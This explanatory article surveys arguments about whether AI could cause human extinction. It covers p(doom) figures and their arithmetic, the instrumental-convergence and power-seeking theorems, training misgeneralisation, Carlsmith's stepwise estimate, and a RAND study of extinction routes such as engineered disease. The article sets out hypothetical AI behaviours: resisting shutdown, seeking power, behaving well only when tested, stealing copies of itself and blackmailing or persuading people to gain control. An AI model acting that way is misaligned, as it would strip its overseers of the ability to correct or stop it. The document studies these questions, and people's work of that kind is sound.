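# Will AI Cause Human Extinction? The Arguments, the Evidence and What the Public Expects

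## What is being claimed: extinction, loss of control, transformation

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. Researchers have written about it since the 1960s, but for most of that time they had a small audience. The audience is now very large, partly because AI researchers, including some at the leading company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that AI might kill off humanity within a decade, as Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Some pioneers of the field and heads of companies that build the most advanced systems take the danger seriously, while other pioneers think it is remote.

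A poll can measure precisely what people believe about the risk of human extinction from AI, but it doesn't make the risk itself any less uncertain.

### Four claims that get run together

Arguments about AI and the end of the world tend to slide between four claims:

- AI kills every human being.
- AI systems take permanent control of human society, against human wishes.
- People use AI to cause death on an enormous scale, for example with an engineered disease.
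- AI changes work, wealth and daily life within a few years, as much as the Industrial Revolution did or more.

Extinction is the most demanding of the three claims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as no living member of *Homo sapiens* remaining, so a disaster that killed billions but left some survivors would not count. People live all over the planet, and some depend much less than others on power grids and global trade. Anyone arguing that AI will cause extinction has to explain what would happen to these people even if civilisation collapsed.

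People could survive a permanent loss of control. In what is commonly called an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over society against human wishes. This results in disempowerment, where humanity permanently loses the ability to decide its own future. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a nonviolent route to disempowerment, in which institutions hand one decision after another to automated systems because the systems seem to do the job better. Each step looks reasonable, but eventually nobody has a practical way to take the decisions back, even though the population may be large, healthy and rich. Permanence is the difficult part to establish, because people delegate all the time and keep their power as long as they can still change the rules or replace the system.

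An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including disempowerment and a collapse that survivors could never reverse. Humanity eventually recovers from other catastrophes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophe" for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, and cites the Black Death as one historical example.

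"Loss of control" is the least clearly defined of these terms. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found no consensus on what it means. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open the possibility of regaining control, while the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment commissioned by governments, describes a situation with no clear way to regain it. Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and they give extinction as an example.

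Misuse differs from takeover in that the harmful aim is a person's rather than the AI system's. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Alignment in this sense does not protect against misuse, because an aligned system may do exactly what a malicious user wants, and could even make the harm worse by obeying. Extinction also does not require a takeover, since a group of people could use AI to help design a pathogen, and if it killed everyone, this would have happened without any AI system taking control.

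Some people accept the danger of AI misuse but reject the idea of AI takeover. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, identified five speakers who found threats such as engineered pathogens and AI-enabled conflict more credible than takeover, which they considered speculative, distant or physically constrained. Five speakers are too few to show how common this view is. It has some support, because evidence on misuse is more readily available, though that evidence does not show that misuse could kill everyone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that the risks of misuse and crime are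 already more pronounced than some of the other risks it compares, both in what models can do and in actual incidents.

Many people expect transformation without expecting disaster. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and then die out or be permanently disempowered. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect superintelligence to arrive soon and stay under its operators' control, giving the first country or company to build it overwhelming power over all the others. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine", the broadest of the three, expect AI to do much of the work that people do now, in some versions nearly all of it, while the economy and the human species carry on. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that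 the camps overlap and that many experts hedge between them.

Some also hold the reverse view, that AI could be dangerous but transformation is not imminent. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (Brookings, 2025) granted that a badly specified superintelligence could be extremely dangerous, but advised policymakers to spend most of their effort on other things because such a system seemed remote. That advice relied on the belief that AI progress had slowed, which is now out of date, but the concession about danger did not depend on timing.

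### Words for how capable AI is, and when

Forecasts about timing, which people in the field call timelines, need a milestone. The most common is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at human level, though definitions vary enough that some writers think it already exists. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It might follow soon after AGI if AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

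Economists often prefer to define the milestone by the work AI can do. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) define transformative AI as AI that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. The published forecasts they collected for its arrival range from 2027 to 2047, partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they are forecasting different kinds of AI.

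### p(doom), and why two figures may not compare

People who discuss the danger often summarize their view as p(doom), their own probability that AI leads to disaster. Published figures cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. According to Axios, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Readers can compare two figures only if they know what outcome and time span each covers and what condition it assumes, and speakers seldom supply all three.

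People who warn of an AI catastrophe may mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Axios lists Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, at 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome, which is a broader category than extinction. Even specialists can confuse these outcomes. Growiec and Prettner cite the philosopher Toby Ord for a probability of about one in six that humans go extinct by 2100. Ord's estimate, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, was for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, so it includes futures in which some people survive.

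Time spans do more damage than one might guess. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 10% within ten years and another puts it at 5% within a hundred years. The figures look as if they differ by a factor of two. To compare them, assume that the risk is the same every year and call it *r*. The chance of surviving *T* years is then (1 − *r*)^*T*, and a total risk *P* over those years gives

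*r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*).

For a 10% risk over ten years, the yearly risk *r* is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. For a 5% risk over a hundred years, it is 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05%. The second person's yearly risk is therefore about one-twentieth of the first's. At the first person's yearly rate, the total risk over a century would be 65%.

The constant rate is only for comparison and may poorly describe what either person thinks. Growiec and Prettner let the yearly risk vary, which suits this subject better because many people expect the risk to be concentrated in the years around the arrival of superintelligence. Someone with that view could consistently put the risk at 10% by 2036 and 12% by 2126, because they think humanity will be fairly safe if it survives the early years.

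Then there is the condition. "If anyone builds superintelligence, the chance of extinction is 50%" and "the chance of extinction is 50%" are different statements, and a person who doubts that anyone will build it can accept the one and deny the other. Growiec and Prettner make the structure explicit by splitting p(doom), which for them means extinction or permanent disempowerment, into four parts. Transformative AI arrives within the period (*p*₁). It takes over the key decisions (*p*₂). Its goals are at odds with long-run human flourishing (*p*₃). Or its goals start out right, but it cannot correct them when circumstances change (*p*₄). Then

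p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, a "radically agnostic" person sets all four probabilities at 0.5 and arrives at 19%. In another, a person who is sure that transformative AI is coming (*p*₁ = 1) gives takeover and misalignment 0.3 each and the failure to self-correct 0.5, and arrives at 20%. The two differ much more on the danger if transformative AI does arrive. Setting *p*₁ to 1 for both doubles the agnostic's figure to 37.5% and leaves the other's unchanged. They made up these inputs to show how the formula behaves, and no expert has endorsed them.

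With so much left unstated, the same person can appear with different numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies much of modern AI, is listed at 50% in Growiec and Prettner's table and at 10–20% in the Axios article. Neither figure has a time span or condition beside it. Hinton has told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess.

Some critics reject the numbers altogether. Two speakers in *Why They Disagree* held that a valid probability needs earlier occurrences and a known mechanism, and that AI doom has neither. That is a fair objection to reading p(doom) as a measured frequency, like an insurer's accident rate. It is a weaker objection to p(doom) as a statement of how confident someone is, which is all that most people who quote one intend. A critic who rejects 50% on these grounds also can't justify asserting 0%.

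### A short history, 1965 to 2025

The idea of runaway machine intelligence goes back at least to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good favored building one soon, writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (reproduced on organism.earth), and he thought it more likely than not that one would appear in the twentieth century. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's condition about control in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*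 and predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed these scattered remarks into a sustained argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In its best-known example, a machine told to make paper clips takes resources from everything else and treats the people who try to stop it as obstacles. The machine needs only a goal and far more ability than its opponents, not hatred of anyone. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* and found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. Many AI researchers were unconvinced, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that prominent figures in the field thought Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction, at a time when AI could barely guide a robot to open a door.

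On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make it a priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, as with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers on that scale. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders had not. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* says the deliberately short statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared that concern. The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, so people with very different values of p(doom) could sign it. The signatures are good evidence that the signatories thought the risk worth serious effort, but no evidence that they thought extinction likely.

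Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing advocates of the extinction view, made a much stronger claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, and they see hope in preventing that. Growiec and Prettner's table lists Yudkowsky's own p(doom) as above 95%, which implies that he also expects someone to build it.

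### What different kinds of evidence could settle

Nobody can observe an extinction in advance, and humanity's survival so far is weak reassurance about machines that do not exist yet. The evidence therefore bears only on parts of the claim. Theoretical arguments can show which assumptions the conclusion depends on and whether it follows from them, but not whether they are true. Tests of AI models and incidents in ordinary use can provide evidence about some of those assumptions, such as whether today's systems ever deceive people or resist being switched off. Measurements of progress can indicate how soon much more capable systems might arrive, but not how they would behave. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that support for one step in a chain of events is not support for the whole chain, a caution that applies to all of this evidence.

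Other evidence concerns judgement and belief. Surveys of AI researchers can show what informed people expect and whether they agree, but not whether they are right. Forecasting tournaments include superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, but they earned that record on short-range questions. Opinion polls can show how the public answers a question worded in a particular way. What people do with their savings and careers is a check on whether they believe what they say. Experiments that show a warning to only some participants can establish whether warnings change minds. The record of the public debate can show how these expectations have affected laws and companies, and the effects may be substantial even if the expectations turn out to be wrong.

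## The argument that advanced AI would take control from humans

The best-known argument that AI would take control from humans starts from the fact that almost any plan goes better if the person or system carrying it out keeps operating, has plenty of resources and meets no interference. If people build AI systems that plan much better than humans do and whose goals differ from human goals, those systems would have a reason to take control and perhaps the ability to do it. The argument has five premises.

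1. Someone will build very capable AI systems that pursue goals.
2. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals.
3. For most goals, it is useful to survive, gather resources and prevent interference.
4. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended.
5. Such systems could win a conflict with humanity.

The argument concludes that advanced AI would disempower humans. Whether people would also die is a separate question. Refuting the argument would not show that AI is safe, because it is one of eleven in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, and some of the others concern human misuse or reckless competition. Researchers have worked out this argument in the most detail, and most of the dispute is about how strong each premise has to be.

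### Systems that pursue goals

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the most careful description of the systems in question. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is good enough to represent what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith called them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". He expected companies to want them because many valuable jobs seem to require planning, though he allowed that collections of narrow tools might do those jobs instead.

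One objection is that a machine might not have goals at all. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that existing technology performs all kinds of tasks without wanting anything, except in a loose and metaphorical sense. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the loose sense is enough. Kraus (2025), reviewing their book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their example of the chess program Stockfish, which defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. They call this "wanting" to win, whatever happens inside the program, and they expect any system trained to succeed to acquire such wants.

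That seems right about Stockfish, but its goals concern only the chess game, and it has never tried to stop anyone from shutting it down. The argument depends on AI systems having goals that concern the wider world and extend well into the future. Companies are moving in that direction by trying to build agents that work more independently on people's behalf.

Some versions of the argument also rely on Good's intelligence explosion to explain how roughly human-level systems would become vastly superhuman. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that defenders of this idea assume rapid, sustained growth in intelligence without enough support. Discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and speeding up most parts of a research process still leaves it limited by the slowest part. This objection is mainly about speed, and Carlsmith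 deliberately put little weight on an explosion. His version of the argument could hold even if progress took decades, although slower progress would give people more time to notice and fix problems.

### Why intelligence would not bring good goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. He used it to oppose the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that it is wrong to harm people. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any end, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. He admitted a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be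 stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis implies that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but it does not show that bad goals are likely. Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, noted that intelligence and certain goals could still go together in practice. Gallow made a similar point about training. If developers train a system for a task, a desire to do that task is a better guess than one picked at random from all possible desires.

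The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the argument relies on two notions of intelligence. A machine that is good only at finding means to a goal might never question that goal, but one with the general intelligence to outwit humanity should also be able to assess whether its goal is worth having. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies with the example of a machine that maximises paperclip production and considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. The machine's only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would produce, so it would judge switching to be a mistake.

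The reply works for a machine with one explicit goal. People usually have several values with no strict ranking, and they revise some in light of others. An AI system with values like that might do the same. The result could be better or worse, and we can't predict which from the orthogonality thesis.

### Why different goals would lead to similar behaviour

In a 2008 talk (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot could do harm. He reasoned that a robot can't win games once it is turned off, so a capable enough robot would try to stop people from turning it off. It would also copy itself onto other machines and take resources, because more computing power means better chess. And it would protect its goal. A machine that loves books, for example, would resist being changed into one that burns them, because its future actions would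 be terrible by its present standards.

Omohundro also argued that self-improving systems would become more consistent. Suppose a machine prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up better off by its own preferences. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such loops, and as it did so it would increasingly behave like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called all these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Many retellings leave out this qualification, which leaves room for designers to try to counteract the drives.

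Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal could require a lot of resources. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could go on building equipment to check that there really were 32, as long as the checking did not set back its other goals. Bostrom also warned that a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits, and turn on them when it no longer did.

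Gallow objected that Bostrom too quickly infers that what is useful to have is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would be useful to most people, yet few try to become billionaires, because trying would take years and probably fail. To test the thesis, Gallow imagined a superintelligence called Sia and assumed, generously to Bostrom, that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He found that in a given decision, rationality alone biases Sia towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. For example, if Sia's only desire is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, taking over the world first would delay her.

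Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even the result about keeping desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, added that how strongly an agent seeks power matters as much as whether it seeks power at all. He would find money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support the conclusion that AI would disempower humanity, the argument has to show that AI systems would seek power so single-mindedly that they would accept humanity's permanent subjection to get it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that these scenarios depict an intelligent agent as serving one overriding goal, when having several values may be part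 of what makes intelligence work in an unpredictable world.

There are two good replies. First, Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has decent values, and the dispute is over whether AI systems will have them. His example does less to refute the argument than to show that it depends on training. Second, people have rarely had a realistic chance of total power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concluded that the convergence thesis contains some truth but may predict little, since it is often impossible to say which option brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. But it predicts more, he argued, for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which are the agents people worry about.

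The argument still suggests that advanced AI would have an incentive to take control, but the strength of that incentive is unknown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends instrumental convergence against Gallow but concedes that knowing only the direction of an incentive is not enough to predict what an AI would do.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put convergence on a mathematical footing. They studied an idealised agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent moves so as to collect as much reward as possible. They defined the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there onwards, across the different reward functions it might have:

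POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which does not count as power over the future. γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

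Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, and the average reward there is 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states can pick the better one. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 2/3 on average, so having a second option raises the agent's power to 2/3.

The theorem starts from any reward function, random or not, and covers every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. In the paper's main example, the agent can stay for good in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, shutdown can be its best choice only when the highest of the four numbers is assigned to the shutdown state. Ignoring ties, that happens in a quarter of the reassignments. Turner and colleagues proved the weaker result that avoiding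 shutdown is optimal in at least half of them, and in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) Turner and Tadepalli raised this to at least three-quarters. The share can grow with the number of states the agent can reach. In the video game Pac-Man, they suggested, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

The theorem shows that, in certain environments, most shufflings of any reward function favour staying switched on. It assumes an optimal agent and a finite, fully visible environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal, and that the shufflings are not equally likely in practice because developers try to choose good reward functions. Their further claim, that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, is a conjecture.

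The first of three difficulties Thorstad raised is that an agent can avoid shutdown without aiming to disempower anyone. An agent devoted to saving whales, for example, would also have reason to stay switched on. The theorem helps explain why people might be unable to stop a dangerous system, but does little to explain why the system would be dangerous in the first place.

His second difficulty is a puzzle he calls Dreamland. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. Dreamland has more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same theorem most shufflings favour going there. If counting options predicts behaviour, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a sensible agent would treat Dreamland as a form of shutdown, counting options doesn't predict behaviour, so it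 doesn't show that agents will avoid ordinary shutdown.

The third objection is that the shufflings need not reflect the values an actual agent is likely to have. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but nobody would say he narrowly escaped having those values, because his upbringing did not assign them at random. Similarly, a forecast depends on which reward functions, or goals, training tends to produce, and the theorem does not model training.

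### Whether training gives AI the intended goals

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on this argument. In Kraus's account, they start from the claim that developers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. Engineers arrange billions of numbers in a simple repeating structure, and a training algorithm adjusts them over trillions of words until the outputs are good. Nobody can predict from the finished numbers what the system will do in a new situation, just as parents cannot read a child's character from its DNA.

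Training therefore selects for behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured humans who survived and reproduced but gave them a taste for ice cream. A liking for sugar and fat helped our ancestors when both were scarce, but it stopped being healthy once supermarkets made both easy to get. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to acquire similar tastes, which lead to helpful behaviour in training but not once the system has more options, and so they call the resulting goals alien. They argue that a superintelligence would look for the most efficient way to satisfy these goals, and they see no reason why that would include keeping people alive.

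Small versions of the problem are easy to find. Thorstad describes a system that developers hoped would stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it according to the height of the red brick's top, and it turned the brick on its end instead. The developers had rewarded the wrong thing, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a suitable reward if the goal happens to match it. In another experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys as a goal in itself, and when keys were plentiful it gathered them instead of opening the chests.

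Thorstad accepts these cases but doubts they show that advanced AI would be catastrophically misaligned. They involve very simple systems, and a goal can be slightly wrong without being catastrophic. An AI that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned but not dangerous. He also thinks language models weaken the argument, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and show a good grasp of human morality. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

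This is a strong objection to the older worry that programmers would have to write human values in code and would leave out something important. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, because a system can understand human values without sharing them, as a con artist can. What a model says it would do with great power is also poor evidence of what it would actually do, because training rewards models for giving that sort of answer.

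The evolutionary analogy also has problems. Kraus points out that no engineer supervised evolution, pausing it to run tests and change course, and that AI companies have to sell useful products that comply with the law. Unlike language models, humans also didn't learn by imitating the writings of beings who already had the intended values. These differences make it plausible that training gets much closer to its target than evolution did, but nobody knows how far a superintelligence's goals could be from that target before people lost out.

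*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that developers can reliably spot bad goals and train them away. Seeking power often helps a system do well on its task, so penalising this behaviour whenever someone notices it may teach the system to seek power discreetly, or only when nobody is watching. Tests on real models provide some evidence of how often this happens.

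### Only one try

Engineers normally make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method will not work for superintelligence. At some point, they argue, there will be a first system that could defeat humanity if it tried. All earlier tests will have been on systems that could not, and a system that behaves well when it has no chance of winning may not do so when it has one. If that first system defeats humanity, nobody will be in a position to fix the mistake and try again. They compare the problem to that of a space probe, which engineers can test only on Earth and cannot repair once it is near Mars.

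Kraus questions whether there would be a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to take control. If ability grows gradually, each generation of systems differs only a little from the last, and developers can use it to study and check the next. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its good solutions from its bad ones. Kraus finds this too sweeping, since some systems may be both capable enough to help and well-behaved enough to use. Gradual growth would still leave part of the problem, because there would be a first system capable of taking control, but that system would face conditions much closer to those in which people had tested its predecessors.

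Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's chances in a conflict with advanced AI to those of a cavalry regiment from 1825 against a modern army. An AI system could think far faster than a person, copy itself in minutes and perhaps invent weapons that nobody has thought of. Carlsmith lists more familiar routes to power, including paying, persuading or blackmailing people and influencing politics, much of which could look like ordinary business for a long time.

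But an intelligent AI system would not automatically be powerful. The modern army in the comparison has two centuries of industry behind it, and an AI system would have to acquire something equivalent while people could still intervene. In Yudkowsky and Soares's own takeover story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself and gets access to biology laboratories, and Kraus notes that better security could have stopped it at either point. Running experiments and building factories would also take time, however intelligent the AI was. Other AI systems might help people resist, too. In *Why They Disagree*, Yann LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by hostile AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yudkowsky and Soares think the other systems would be just as badly aligned and could side with each other instead.

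A popular short version of the argument is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are smarter, so smarter machines would control the fate of humans. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but don't control their fate. People also have a great deal of influence over how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees had none over how humans evolved.

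### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith went further than most by putting a number on every step. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have come true.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
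| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures, for the difficulty of alignment and the step to disempowerment, lower the total the most. Carlsmith thought a perfectly aligned system would be very hard to build, but that it might be easier to build one that behaved well enough in the circumstances it actually met. He also thought ordinary testing would catch many problems. On disempowerment, he noted that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expected people to fight back after a disaster of that size with recalls, laws and perhaps global bans, just as they had turned away from human cloning and, in some countries, cut back on nuclear power.

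He published the estimate in April 2021, and in May 2022 he added a note that it had risen to more than 10%. If AI progress since then has made the first two steps certain, setting them to 100% raises the total to 9.9%, which would account for much of that rise. This calculation leaves the later figures unchanged, but they could rise too, because there is less time to solve alignment if advanced AI arrives earlier.

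Some people think that multiplying the probabilities of successive steps makes the estimate too low. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Any event will look unlikely if someone splits it into enough stages and gives each a cautious-sounding probability. Six stages at 80% give 26%, and twelve give 7%. The multiplication is valid if each probability is conditional on the stages before it, but those conditions are hard to imagine. Someone judging the fifth step has to picture a world in which misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage despite all the warnings, and it is easy to picture today's world instead. Carlsmith agreed that this was a danger. He also agreed that a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, which makes the product a lower bound, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that.

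His defence was that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check was weak, as he more or less admitted, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six steps, so the second estimate was not independent of the first.

The figure depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. Raising the three middle steps from 40%, 65% and 40% to 60%, 80% and 60% increases the total from 5% to 14%, and it would be hard to show that either set is more reasonable. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already took the risk seriously. The estimate is most useful for finding out where two people disagree, because someone at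 1% and someone at 40% can go through the table and compare their numbers for each step.

### Whether anything could prove it wrong

Critics often say that the argument can't be falsified, because an AI system that behaves badly confirms the fear, one that behaves well may be biding its time, and the catastrophe is always predicted for the future.

The charge that the argument can't be tested doesn't fit every version of it. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to see his claims "falsified or confirmed", and several of his steps, such as power-seeking AI causing a trillion dollars of damage, would be visible long before the last. The charge applies more to Yudkowsky and Soares, because their claim about what happens "if anyone builds it" has no date, and survival while nobody has built it isn't evidence either way.

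Disputes about the future also commonly depend on things that nobody can check yet. *Why They Disagree* compared LeCun's reasoning with Roman Yampolskiy's and found that they agreed about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. They differed over how fast AI will become capable and whether people could recover from its failures. Those are empirical questions, so evidence can help answer them, even if much of it arrives late.

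Critics have a point about the claim that AI would bide its time. Suppose someone thinks a system is 50% likely to be misaligned, and an aligned system would always pass a certain safety test. If a misaligned system would pass only 20% of the time, a pass should lower the 50% to 17%. If a misaligned system would always pass, because it can tell that it is being tested, the figure should stay at 50%. So someone who assumes perfect deception can't treat good behaviour as evidence of alignment, and can't cite bad behaviour in tests as typical of what such systems would do. Someone who thinks deception is possible but imperfect has to accept a long run of good behaviour as some evidence of alignment, and more so if researchers learn to read a system's goals from its internal workings instead of relying on what it does.

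## Whether an AI takeover would kill everyone

The takeover argument concludes that people would lose the ability to decide their own future. Extinction requires a further step, in which everyone also dies, and many discussions of AI risk cover that step in a sentence. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that it needs a separate argument. That argument has to show both that an AI could kill everyone and that it would, either deliberately or as a side effect of something else.

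### Whether AI could kill everyone

In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started out sceptical of the danger. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", and they tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation.

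Nuclear war looked the least likely to kill everyone. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all, there would be too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer expects some people would survive and could rebuild the population.

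The team found disease harder to dismiss. They thought an engineered disease could probably be almost always fatal and spread worldwide. But a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Leaving fewer than 4,000 survivors from a world population of about 8.2 billion would mean missing fewer than one person in two million. Some communities would also cut themselves off once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way.

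Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move as far as the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to get these gases made on a huge scale without international monitors stopping it.

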